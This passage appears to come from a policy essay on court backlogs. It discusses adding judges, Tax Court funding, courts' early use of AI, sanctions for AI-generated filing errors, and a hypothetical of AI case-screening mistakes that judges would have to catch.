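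Hiring more judges can speed up courts without making them less accurate or fair. Legal Newsline reported that after Texas created new courts in Harris County, which includes Houston, the number of pending cases fell and judges ruled faster on several important motions. The obstacle is money, although the sums are small compared with what is at stake. Congress gave the Tax Court $55 million for fiscal 2026, about a sixth of what Project Soy would have saved one company. The court expected to need another $10 million from a temporary fund to keep running.

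Courts are already trying AI. More than 60% of federal judges have used it at least once, according to Saxena (2026) in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, and a Texas project uses it to sort cases by type. But Americans showed little trust in AI to make courtroom decisions in a National Center for State Courts survey reported by Michigan News Source. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,200 instances in which courts had sanctioned people for AI-generated errors, and judges who use the same tools can make the same errors.

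Sorting cases is safer than deciding them, but it still has a drawback. Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 complaints, of which 100 have merit, and marks five of those 100 as hopeless. If judges dismiss whatever it marks, five people lose good claims. Judges could catch those mistakes by reading every marked complaint, but they would lose much of the time the system saved.
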